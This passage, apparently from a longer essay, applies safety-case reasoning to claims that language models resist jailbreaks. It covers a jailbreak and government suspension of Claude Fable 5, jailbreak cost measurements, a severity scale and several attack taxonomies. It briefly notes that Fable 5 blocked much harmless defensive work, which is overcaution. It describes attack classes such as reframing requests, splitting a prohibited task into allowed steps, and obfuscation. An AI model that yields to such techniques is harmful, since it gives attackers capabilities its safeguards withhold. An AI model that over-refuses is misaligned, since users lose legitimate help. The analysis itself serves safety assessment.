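Positive cases have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss a teaching example by Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. The father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case makes four positive claims: Tim has met the legal requirements, he has never had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. These seem sensible, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether they are enough, and would like to see statistics on how safely young men drive.

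Most safety cases include a step from "the designers have dealt with each of these hazards" to "the designers have dealt with all the hazards". Critics object that this step can never be conclusive, since nobody can know that the list of hazards is complete. Rushby answers by adding a subclaim that the listed hazards are the only ones, so the conclusion must be true if all the subclaims are. He denies that this is a trick, because reviewers now know to direct their doubts at the evidence for the added subclaim. That evidence covers what method of hazard analysis the engineers used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past.

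The two kinds of case need the same premise. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the positive claims that each listed fault is absent. The added subclaim has to justify the step

(S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C

Each S is the negation of the corresponding D, so this is the completeness premise turned round. In logic, the two statements are equivalent.

It is therefore not obvious why anyone should prefer one kind of case to the other. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer positive cases for a philosophical reason: they would rather show that a system is safe than show that it is not unsafe. The two claims are equivalent in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which accepts only proofs that construct what they prove. Bloomfield and Rushby share the intuitionists' preference without adopting their rules. They concede that a step over hazards can't fully meet this ideal, because engineers who take it are really saying that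 "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

Bloomfield and colleagues also give a practical reason, which seems stronger. They quote a colleague's remark that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Engineers should raise doubts while they write the case, and by the end they should have refuted the doubts, changed the system or accepted a few small risks. Reviewers should then receive a clear account of why the system is safe.

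The inventors of eliminative argumentation don't claim that it can do without the premise that no doubt is missing. They compare the list of defeaters to a hazard analysis, which is unlikely to find every hazard, and they aim to find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable. They defend the method as a better way to search for doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues largely agree about the search and tell people who write positive cases to generate doubts on purpose. The two sides disagree mainly about what the finished document should look like.

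Eliminative and positive cases can both be useful for jailbreaks. Reviewers of an eliminative case can see what the developer considered and may notice what is missing. A positive case can do better if it gives a reason that also covers faults nobody listed. At CERN, for example, the equipment extracts the beam whenever the signal stops, so the engineers do not need to list every way a transmission line could break.

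### How sure is sure enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby want belief in a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no new information would undermine its justification. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby 2020) takes this idea from epistemology. Philosophers since Plato traditionally understood knowledge as justified true belief. In 1912 Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this view. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is in fact two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. Her belief is not indefeasible, because she would lose her reason for it if she learned that the clock had stopped.

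A developer could be in Alice's position. Its list of doubts might omit a dozen kinds of attack that the model happens to resist anyway. The developer would then be right that the model resists jailbreaks, but would have a bad reason for believing it.

Rushby adds that, since nobody is omniscient, the realistic standard is that we cannot *imagine* any new information that would change our minds. This is much weaker, because it depends on what people can imagine. If Alice had never heard of a clock stopping, her belief would meet this standard.

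Rushby anticipates the objection that nobody can know they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns". He replies that the standard is valuable because it is demanding. Engineers have to argue that they have thought of everything, and reviewers can try to prove them wrong. This is good advice, and several independent reviewers will probably think of more doubts than a single engineer would. But the reviewers' failure to think of further doubts is good evidence that none is missing only if people like them, working on systems like this one, usually find the doubts that matter.

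### Why engineers can often trust their lists

Some fields offer good support for the premise that no doubt is missing, and the traditional airliner is probably the most favourable case. Rushby notes that engineers can model the flow of air over a wing more accurately than they can model almost anything else. An aircraft's flaps and landing gear are simple devices that fail in familiar ways, and the pilots and air traffic controllers are trained and disciplined. Engineers who ask what could go wrong therefore have good theories and decades of accident reports to guide them.

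Regulators also require designs that make the question easier. An airliner needs to respond differently to its controls in the warm, dense air near the ground and in the cold, thin air at cruising height. A single program could adapt itself to these conditions, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable. Manufacturers instead use up to 30 separate sets of control rules, which regulators certify one by one. Rushby thinks this caution is reasonable because adaptive control played a part in the crash of a NASA X-15 spaceplane.

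Engineers can sometimes prove that no counterexample exists. The proof applies only to their mathematical description of the system, and the real system may differ from that description. For this reason, *Perfect Argument* (2015), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, applies eliminative argumentation to proofs.

Aviation's safety record supports its methods. According to Rushby, by 2017 no aircraft accident or serious incident had been traced to a flaw in software development, though some had involved flawed requirements, which fall under different guidelines. He admits that nobody understands very well why the software guidelines work. Hazard analysis has also failed in other settings, and Rushby blames the Fukushima nuclear meltdown on an inappropriate assessment of hazards.

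Engineers can't replace the completeness premise with more testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that catastrophic failures on an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. To reach the required level by testing alone, they would need to run the system for about 115,000 years.

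They need some confidence that the software contains no critical fault at all. Rushby expresses its value in a formula for the probability that a system survives n uses:

P(survive n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that the system has no fault, and q is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one use. Suppose p is 0.9, q is one in a million, and the aircraft make 100 million flights. A faulty system would almost certainly fail during those flights, so the second term is close to zero. But the probability of survival is still 0.9, and it would stay there even if the aircraft made more flights. This minimum comes entirely from the engineers' judgement that the system has no fault, which they can defend only if they have not overlooked a hazard.

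They do not have to defend the judgement for every future flight at once, because when an airliner enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few months and the first few aircraft. If these fly safely, that experience supports confidence in a further period with a larger fleet. Investigators examine every incident, and the authorities can ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems. If the engineers missed a hazard, the industry has a reasonable chance of discovering it before it causes many accidents.

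This reasoning transfers poorly to jailbreaks. The formula assumes that the uses are independent, but attackers choose their prompts to expose faults, which passengers do not do when they choose flights. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, he can reuse it and share it. A million ordinary conversations without a jailbreak are therefore weak evidence about the next conversation with someone who is attempting a jailbreak.

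### Alternatives nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a general version of the problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the correct theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that, in the past, scientists often had not considered the correct theory. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that cells throughout a parent's body send particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles shape the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and concludes that scientists today have probably also failed to conceive of serious rivals to their most fundamental theories.

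Stanford does not reject all eliminative reasoning. It can be reliable when people have good reason to think they have considered all the plausible alternatives. The dispute is about when they have such a reason, and his answer depends on the record of people doing the same kind of work.

Michael Devitt, another philosopher, replied in 2011 that the record is out of date. Scientists now have better methods and instruments than Darwin had, so his failure is weak evidence that they will fail too. Stanford has since argued that modern science may be worse in one respect, because peer review and competition for grants discourage unusual ideas.

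Devitt's reply works well for aircraft. Engineers have become better at finding hazards, while the physics of flight has stayed the same. People who test language models are improving too, but so are the attackers, who can use many of the same tools. Developers also keep releasing models with new abilities, each of which may give attackers something else to try. It is unclear whether the testers are catching up.

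UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so the record so far is not encouraging. Not all of these jailbreaks count against the completeness premise. Where the expert used a publicly known weakness, a developer could have listed it but failed to close it. But a list of every publicly known technique would have omitted the new one that took more than 7 hours, although a broader entry might have covered it.

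### Predictable systems in a predictable world

Rushby argues that assurance depends on two assumptions. Engineers must be able to predict how the system will behave in the world, and with enough effort they must be able to gain almost complete insight into that behaviour. He thinks these assumptions are credible only when both the system and its environment are predictable.

A self-driving car fails on both counts. It uses machine learning to interpret what its cameras see, so engineers can't easily work out from its design what it will do, and it shares the road with people who behave unpredictably. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can build a case for such a system after the fact, because machine learning doesn't provide the kind of structure and design that would give engineers reasons to believe the system is safe. Language models have the same defect, and their environment is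 worse because some users deliberately try to make them fail, which most drivers don't do to a self-driving car.

For unpredictable conditions, Rushby advises engineers to keep insisting that nothing has been overlooked but to accept weaker evidence for some of the claims. His example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. A future autopilot could estimate the speed from satellite positions and recent readings. Engineers could not guarantee that the estimates would be accurate enough, but they could still show that they had planned for the loss of the sensors. This advice is of limited use against jailbreaks, where the premise that nothing has been overlooked is harder to support than the claims themselves.

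He also suggests claiming less, since engineers may be able to predict a weak property of a system when they cannot predict a strong one. The library can't hope to list every way a visitor might ever get the ending out of its assistant. It has a better chance if it claims only that visitors who type in English and have ten minutes each will not get it this month.

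## What a claim of jailbreak resistance can say

The library's narrower claim is easier to defend because fewer discoveries would prove it wrong. Language model developers can also choose how much to claim. When people disagree about whether a model resists jailbreaks, they are often arguing about different claims, and four of these come up repeatedly.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | A finding that would refute it |
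|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | No way of prompting the model gets past its safeguards | One prompt that gets one answer the safeguards should have blocked |
| No universal jailbreak | No single technique gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests | One such technique, however long it took to find |
| Cost | No attacker of a stated kind can find a universal jailbreak within a stated budget of time or money | One universal jailbreak that such an attacker found within the budget |
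| Harm | The expected harm from misuse is below a stated threshold | Evidence about any part of the estimate that pushes the total over the threshold |

The top three claims differ only in which attacks they cover. Let s(a) be the share of a fixed set of harmful requests on which attack a succeeds, and let u be the share above which an attack counts as universal. The claims are then:

No jailbreak: s(a) = 0 for every attack a

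No universal jailbreak: s(a) ≤ u for every attack a

Cost: s(a) ≤ u for every attack a that the stated attacker can find for less than k

Each line follows from the one above it, so a developer who proved that no jailbreak exists would also have proved the other two claims. Refuting a claim also refutes every claim above it. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak within the budget, all three claims are false. If he has to spend ten times the budget, the cost claim is not refuted. A jailbreak that works on only one harmful request refutes only the no-jailbreak claim.

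The harm claim is about what attackers go on to do. Whether it holds depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they succeed, how much its help adds to what they could already do, and how quickly the developer stops them. One jailbreak refutes the claim only if it changes these numbers enough. If a hired tester finds a universal jailbreak and the developer patches it the next day, the expected harm barely changes. Even a disaster would not strictly refute the claim, just as a house fire would not prove that an insurer was wrong to put the chance of one that year at one in a thousand.

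### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead. Anyone who got past the classifiers could therefore use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to everyone.

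Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to break a system, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, the participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked for a specific task. The stronger claim, that no jailbreak of any kind exists, was therefore already false at launch, and Anthropic knew it.

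The post also reports that UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak despite having only a brief period to test the model. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make any that remained slow and resource-intensive enough for its staff to catch them before attackers used them at scale. The company was therefore making claims about the time and resources a universal jailbreak would take and the harm it could do. It did not claim that none exists, and three days later it said that people would probably find one eventually.

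Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports further counterexamples to the no-jailbreak claim. 0DIN, which researches AI jailbreaks, found that 11 techniques it already knew worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day. The number was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This looks like substantial progress, but the no-jailbreak claim is of little use for comparing the models because it is false for all three.

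*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects press reports of what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the model. Amazon researchers had got it to provide cyberattack information it was supposed to withhold. The next day the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

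The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Other officials told Politico that they imposed the controls only after spending hours asking the company to work with them. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, and that nobody had told it about a national security threat before then.

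Anthropic replied the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass, as far as the company understood, was narrow. It suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases of frontier models would essentially stop.

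### What the bypass refuted

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says Anthropic is not paying her. She told *The Atlantic* that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues, but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code (quoted in Willison, 2026). She called this "the model working as intended", because defenders need help finding and patching bugs.

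The library assistant behaved in much the same way when it refused to name the killer and then put the name in the answer key of a quiz. In both cases, a different request got past a safeguard. By the ordinary definition, the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, which refutes the claim that none exists. Anthropic replied that the behaviour fell within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. This makes the jailbreak less serious, but the claim can still hold only if the developer said beforehand that answers within the margin don't count.

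The Amazon finding did not refute the claim that no universal jailbreak exists. By Anthropic's account, the technique gave access to only one kind of routine defensive work. A narrow jailbreak can still act as an undercutting defeater and slightly weaken the case for the broader claim. Red teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5, and a reviewer who learned of the finding should ask how widely those teams had searched. The answer may be reassuring, because testers looking for a universal jailbreak have little reason to report a technique that only gets bugs fixed.

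It is less clear which claim the officials wanted Anthropic to support. If they wanted the company to block the reported technique, their request was reasonable, and Anthropic met it within 18 days. If they wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards, they were asking for the no-jailbreak claim, which Anthropic treats as unachievable in its statement.

The outcome fits the milder demand, because the government lifted the controls on 30 June even though Anthropic's new classifier still misses the reported technique in a small fraction of cases. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision. No customer could use Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future frontier models before release.

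The government had a better argument about harm. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk, because none was more capable than Mythos. A hole in a model's safeguards matters more when the model's abilities are more dangerous, and on 12 June officials could not easily tell how much the technique could unlock. UK AISI's partial success gave them some reason to fear that a small bypass might grow into a large one. Semafor also reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations.

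Anthropic responded by measuring how much an attacker would gain from the technique. It reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If this is right, the technique added almost nothing to the expected harm. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

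On this evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about the bypass itself. But most of the evidence comes from the company, which gathered much of it after the officials had decided. In a few hours, officials can't check a developer's claim that a hole is small.

Anthropic's own harm claim was also rather loose. Anthropic said that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. This sets no threshold, and if those models are too dangerous, a comparable one is too.

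### Ranking doubts by severity

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and the company had no agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
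- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill he needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily he could get hold of the technique in the first place.

Anthropic adds up the scores and assigns the jailbreak to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors aren't allowed to lower the result, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because the developer can't patch the jailbreak soon or because it works together with another one.

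If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 too, provided Anthropic's comparison with other models is accurate.

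The criteria roughly match the differences between the four claims. Even a CJS-0 jailbreak refutes the claim that no jailbreak exists. Breadth matters for whether a universal jailbreak exists. Ease of weaponization and discoverability matter for how much effort an attack takes, and capability gain matters mainly for the claim about harm.

Eliminative argumentation counts closed doubts, which gives every doubt the same weight. A developer could use the scale to repair this weakness by writing next to each residual doubt the severity of the jailbreak that would exist if the doubt were true. A regulator would read a score of 19|20 very differently if the open doubt were rated CJS-4 rather than CJS-1. The developer could also promise in advance not to release a model with an open doubt above a certain level, so that nobody would have to negotiate the standard under deadline pressure.

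This use goes beyond what Anthropic proposes, and it would be less reliable. Anthropic's assessors rate jailbreaks that have already been found, so they can see what each one does. A developer rating an open doubt has to guess, and can't rate a doubt that nobody has thought of. Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A broad jailbreak that only a few specialists could find might get the same level as a narrow one that anyone could look up.

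Developers also have a conflict of interest, since they are writing the scale that officials may use to judge their models. Amazon's involvement helps a little, because its researchers reported the June bypass, but Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has tried to measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in June and July 2026 with 360 harmful requests across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In the notation above, u is 0.75, and the set of requests covers a single domain. Anthropic's launch post has a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak lets someone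 use the model as if it had no safeguards.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than a hundred million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they screened each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
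|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok, compared with more than three in four of the expert's attacks. An attacker with some experience would therefore need far fewer attempts than the price suggests. The price is also an average, so a lucky beginner could succeed on the first attempt.

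The counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, while counting about 2% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 62%, and the researchers would not have counted it as universal.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound based on the failed attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, stresses that this is not a certificate of safety. The bound applies to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the model and adjust to its answers. They say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. $14,000 is also a small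 sum for a criminal gang or a hostile state.

The zeros in the table therefore support a claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes for attackers who combine fixed techniques. They are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

The leaderboard matters for the harm claim too, since attackers can choose between models. Someone refused by Fable 5 can try jailbreaking Grok for $58, so strong safeguards on one model may prevent less harm than its developer expects. Cheap jailbreaks of other models can also lower severity ratings, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have, including other models. This is a sensible way to measure how much danger one jailbreak adds, but several developers could each use it to excuse themselves while the total danger remained high.

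The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that in UK AISI's tests, finding one took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A claim about effort therefore has to specify the topic as well as the budget. Davies also found that models' capabilities accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

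A cost claim makes the completeness premise less demanding, because the developer has to list only the attacks that a stated attacker could find within the budget. But the developer also has to say what that attacker already knows, which can change suddenly. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend $50,000, but once they publish it, others only have to look it up. A cost claim should therefore have an expiry date, or the developer should at least promise to reassess it whenever someone publishes a new technique.

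### Has anyone found a universal jailbreak since?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 since it returned. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either model. This finding is weaker than saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers substantial help. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to find might not qualify as critical.

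Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding one. But in ten sessions they divided a prohibited task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done this unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 made little difference. Still, the result shows that a model can contribute to harm without being jailbroken, so a developer can't establish the harm claim just by showing that no jailbreak exists.

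Anthropic had also changed what it forbids. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so much of what Amazon reported as a bypass in June was permitted by September. The change had good reasons, since defenders need this help and Fable 5 had interrupted a lot of harmless work. But a developer can reduce the number of jailbreaks by permitting more uses, so a claim of resistance needs to include the list of uses that were forbidden during testing.

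The lack of a confirmed universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it would be in ordinary software security. AI Frontiers argues that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies, so some jailbreaks may never become public. Criminals have even less reason to announce theirs. The software also keeps changing. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The hours testers spent on Fable 5 support a claim about Fable 5.2 only if the newer version's safeguards still stop the same attacks, which someone has to test.

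## Whether attack classes can be listed

To find out whether a new version of a model stops the same attacks as the old one, a developer first has to decide which attacks count as the same. Nobody can list every attack individually. Damianakis and Psounis point out in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) can receive about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of only 50 tokens. Each doubt on the developer's list therefore has to concern an attack class, which is a group of jailbreaks that work for the same reason or make the same kind of change to the input.

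The choice of classes matters because the developer will test a few members of each and draw a conclusion about the rest. A class is useful for this if its members tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the library's assistant now refuses to write quizzes about the detective novel. This is some evidence that it will refuse to write a crossword too, but only if quizzes and crosswords belong to the same class.

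### Three ways to sort jailbreaks

The most literal way to list attack classes is to sort jailbreaks by technique. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from a collection of 932 papers. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 attacks. One well-known attack had 29 names across 376 papers. At its finest level, their taxonomy has 507 categories, 316 of which are kinds of jailbreak. The researchers added 106 of the 507 categories that no paper in the collection mentioned, partly by reasoning about what attackers might try.

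Even these leaves can be broad. Sixty hold ten or more distinct techniques, and one holds 126. People also disagree about where an attack belongs. When two annotators sorted the same 115 attacks, they agreed on the exact leaf with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but two careful engineers could still disagree about whether a known class covers an attack.

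Software may not group attacks together even when they use the same technique. Damianakis and Psounis used software to group 4,663 attack templates by similarity, instructing it to focus on how each text was built. Two templates with the same set of techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark (a standard set of tests), but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different benchmarks. Pairs chosen at random landed in the same group 15% of the time. The software was not a safeguard, so this does not show that a safeguard would catch one template and miss the other. But it is a reason not to assume that a safeguard which recognises one benchmark's version of a technique will recognise another's.

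Sorting attacks by the attacker's intent has a similar problem. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts jailbreaks that span several messages this way and finds substantial differences among methods within a group, so a defence against one method might have no effect on another.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) instead proposes two reasons why safety training fails. Competing objectives arise when a model's training to be capable and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. Mismatched generalisation arises when safety training does not extend to a kind of input that the model learned to handle during its much broader general training. At the library, a request for a quiz might exploit competing objectives, because writing a good answer key conflicts with keeping the secret. A question in French might exploit mismatched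 generalisation, if the assistant's training in keeping secrets was all in English.

This approach is attractive because attacks with the same cause should succeed or fail together, so removing the cause would stop them all. But it is hard to know whether the list of causes is complete. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) added a third cause, lack of robustness, in which safety training includes too few examples of some kinds of harmful request. It also added a category for attacks that mix causes. Wei and colleagues may have overlooked a cause, or lack of robustness may be a milder form of mismatched generalisation, since one involves too few examples and the other none. An engineer classifying a new jailbreak would need a way to tell the two apart.

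The causes also concern only the training of the model itself, and the classifiers around it can fail for reasons of their own.

The third approach is to sort attacks by the channel through which the input arrives, such as the user's messages, an uploaded file, a web page, an image or the output of a software tool. The developer built the channels, so it can check its list against the system's design, much as an engineer can check a list of code blocks against the program. If the assistant accepts only text, nobody can jailbreak it with an image. New features add channels, such as saved memories or messages from other AI agents, but the developer should know when it is adding one.

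But most of the jailbreaks discussed so far arrive through a single channel, the user's own messages, so a class for that channel is almost as broad as the class of all jailbreaks.

### Broad classes and narrow ones

The library could divide all attempts to get the ending into direct requests and everything else. This list is certainly complete. The librarian can rule out the first class in a morning, but to rule out the second she would have to show that no indirect request will ever work, which is nearly the whole claim. She could instead list quizzes, crosswords, questions in French and requests for a bedtime story based on the plot. She can test each of these, but she has no reason to think the list is complete.

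More formally, let A₁ to Aₙ be classes that together contain every possible attack, and let Dᵢ be the doubt that some attack in Aᵢ succeeds. The completeness premise is then true, because any successful jailbreak must belong to one of the classes. But the elimination premise now requires every attack in every class to fail, and that is what the claim C says:

(¬D₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ) ↔ C

Sorting the attacks into classes makes the claim easier to prove only if the developer has, for each class, a reason that covers every attack in it, including those that nobody has tried.

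PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, is an example of this with real attacks. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. This overlaps with jailbreaking, but a prompt injection may break only an application's own rules, for example by making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor. Damianakis and Psounis asked which parts of a text an attacker could change while still requesting the same thing, rather than starting from a collection of attacks. They arrived at six classes: instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation, social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion. These divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

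PIAtlas can classify every prompt injection, because any text that fails the tests for the other classes goes into instruction manipulation. It still describes its coverage as "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee". In support, it reports that a review of 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes found none that needed a seventh class. This is a serious test of the taxonomy, but a weaker one than it sounds, because an annotator can always put an unfamiliar attack in the catch-all class. A gap will show only if somebody checks whether the label explains why the attack works.

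Instruction manipulation, the catch-all class, would also be very hard to rule out. It appears in more than 99% of the 4,663 templates that the authors labelled from benchmarks, so a developer who could show that no attack in this class works would have little need to consider the other five classes.

Damianakis and Psounis would also add a class if a new kind of attack met four conditions. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not be a technique of an existing class, call for its own kind of defence, and recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. These rules are sensible for keeping a taxonomy stable, but a developer relying on the list for safety can't wait until a new attack has appeared in three sources or incidents.

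Narrow lists, by contrast, tend to be incomplete. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, down from a peak of about 27% in late 2023. They treat the 18% as an apparent rate, partly because their software tended to miss lesser-known attacks. Even so, their list of 507 entries is not complete if it is still growing at anything like this rate, and estimating how much it omits is a separate problem.

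Some evidence supports the list. Iyer and colleagues checked it against an independent survey that cited 26 relevant attack papers. Their collection lacked 18 of these, but the taxonomy already contained every technique the 18 papers described, because other papers in the collection had cited them. The check therefore shows that the list is good at including attacks that researchers already discuss, but not that it includes attacks nobody has published.

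Other taxonomies use an intermediate number of classes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by the main way they get past safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses eight categories, also based on how the attacks work.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Why safety training fails | 2 |
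| Peláez-González and colleagues | Why safety training fails | 4, including mixed attacks |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Which part of the text the attacker changes | 6, with 34 techniques |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Main way of getting past safeguards | 7 |
| Maple and colleagues | How the attack works | 8 |
| Iyer and colleagues | Technique | 507 leaves |

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes for classifying jailbreaks and report that no two divide up the methods of building an attack the same way. If jailbreaks fell into obvious natural groups, researchers working separately should find roughly the same ones. Different schemes can each be useful, but a developer can't defend its list by saying that it simply names the kinds of jailbreak that exist.

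Maple and colleagues use 12 known attacks to represent the categories in their benchmark. They say these attacks do not cover every variant, and they leave out images and multi-turn conversations. Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% without the attacks to about 19% with 11 of them (the researchers dropped one because of a grading problem). This is a reasonable way to compare models, but if a model resisted all 12 attacks, its developer would still have tested only one or two members of a typical category.

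A complete list can also lead a developer to test the wrong things. Damianakis and Psounis applied the same six classes to two sets of attacks and found obfuscation in only 5% of the benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample from a contest whose participants were attacking live defences. A developer that divided its testing according to the benchmarks would have tested very little for obfuscation, which people use heavily against live defences.

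A developer can still close a broad class of attacks, but only with a defence that works against every member for the same reason. Not accepting images, for example, stops all image attacks, including those nobody has thought of. Damianakis and Psounis name a type of defence for each of their six classes, but these defences make attacks harder without ruling them out. They report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. For the text that users type, nobody seems to have a defence that closes a whole class, short of refusing to answer.

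### An argument built on a catalogue of attacks

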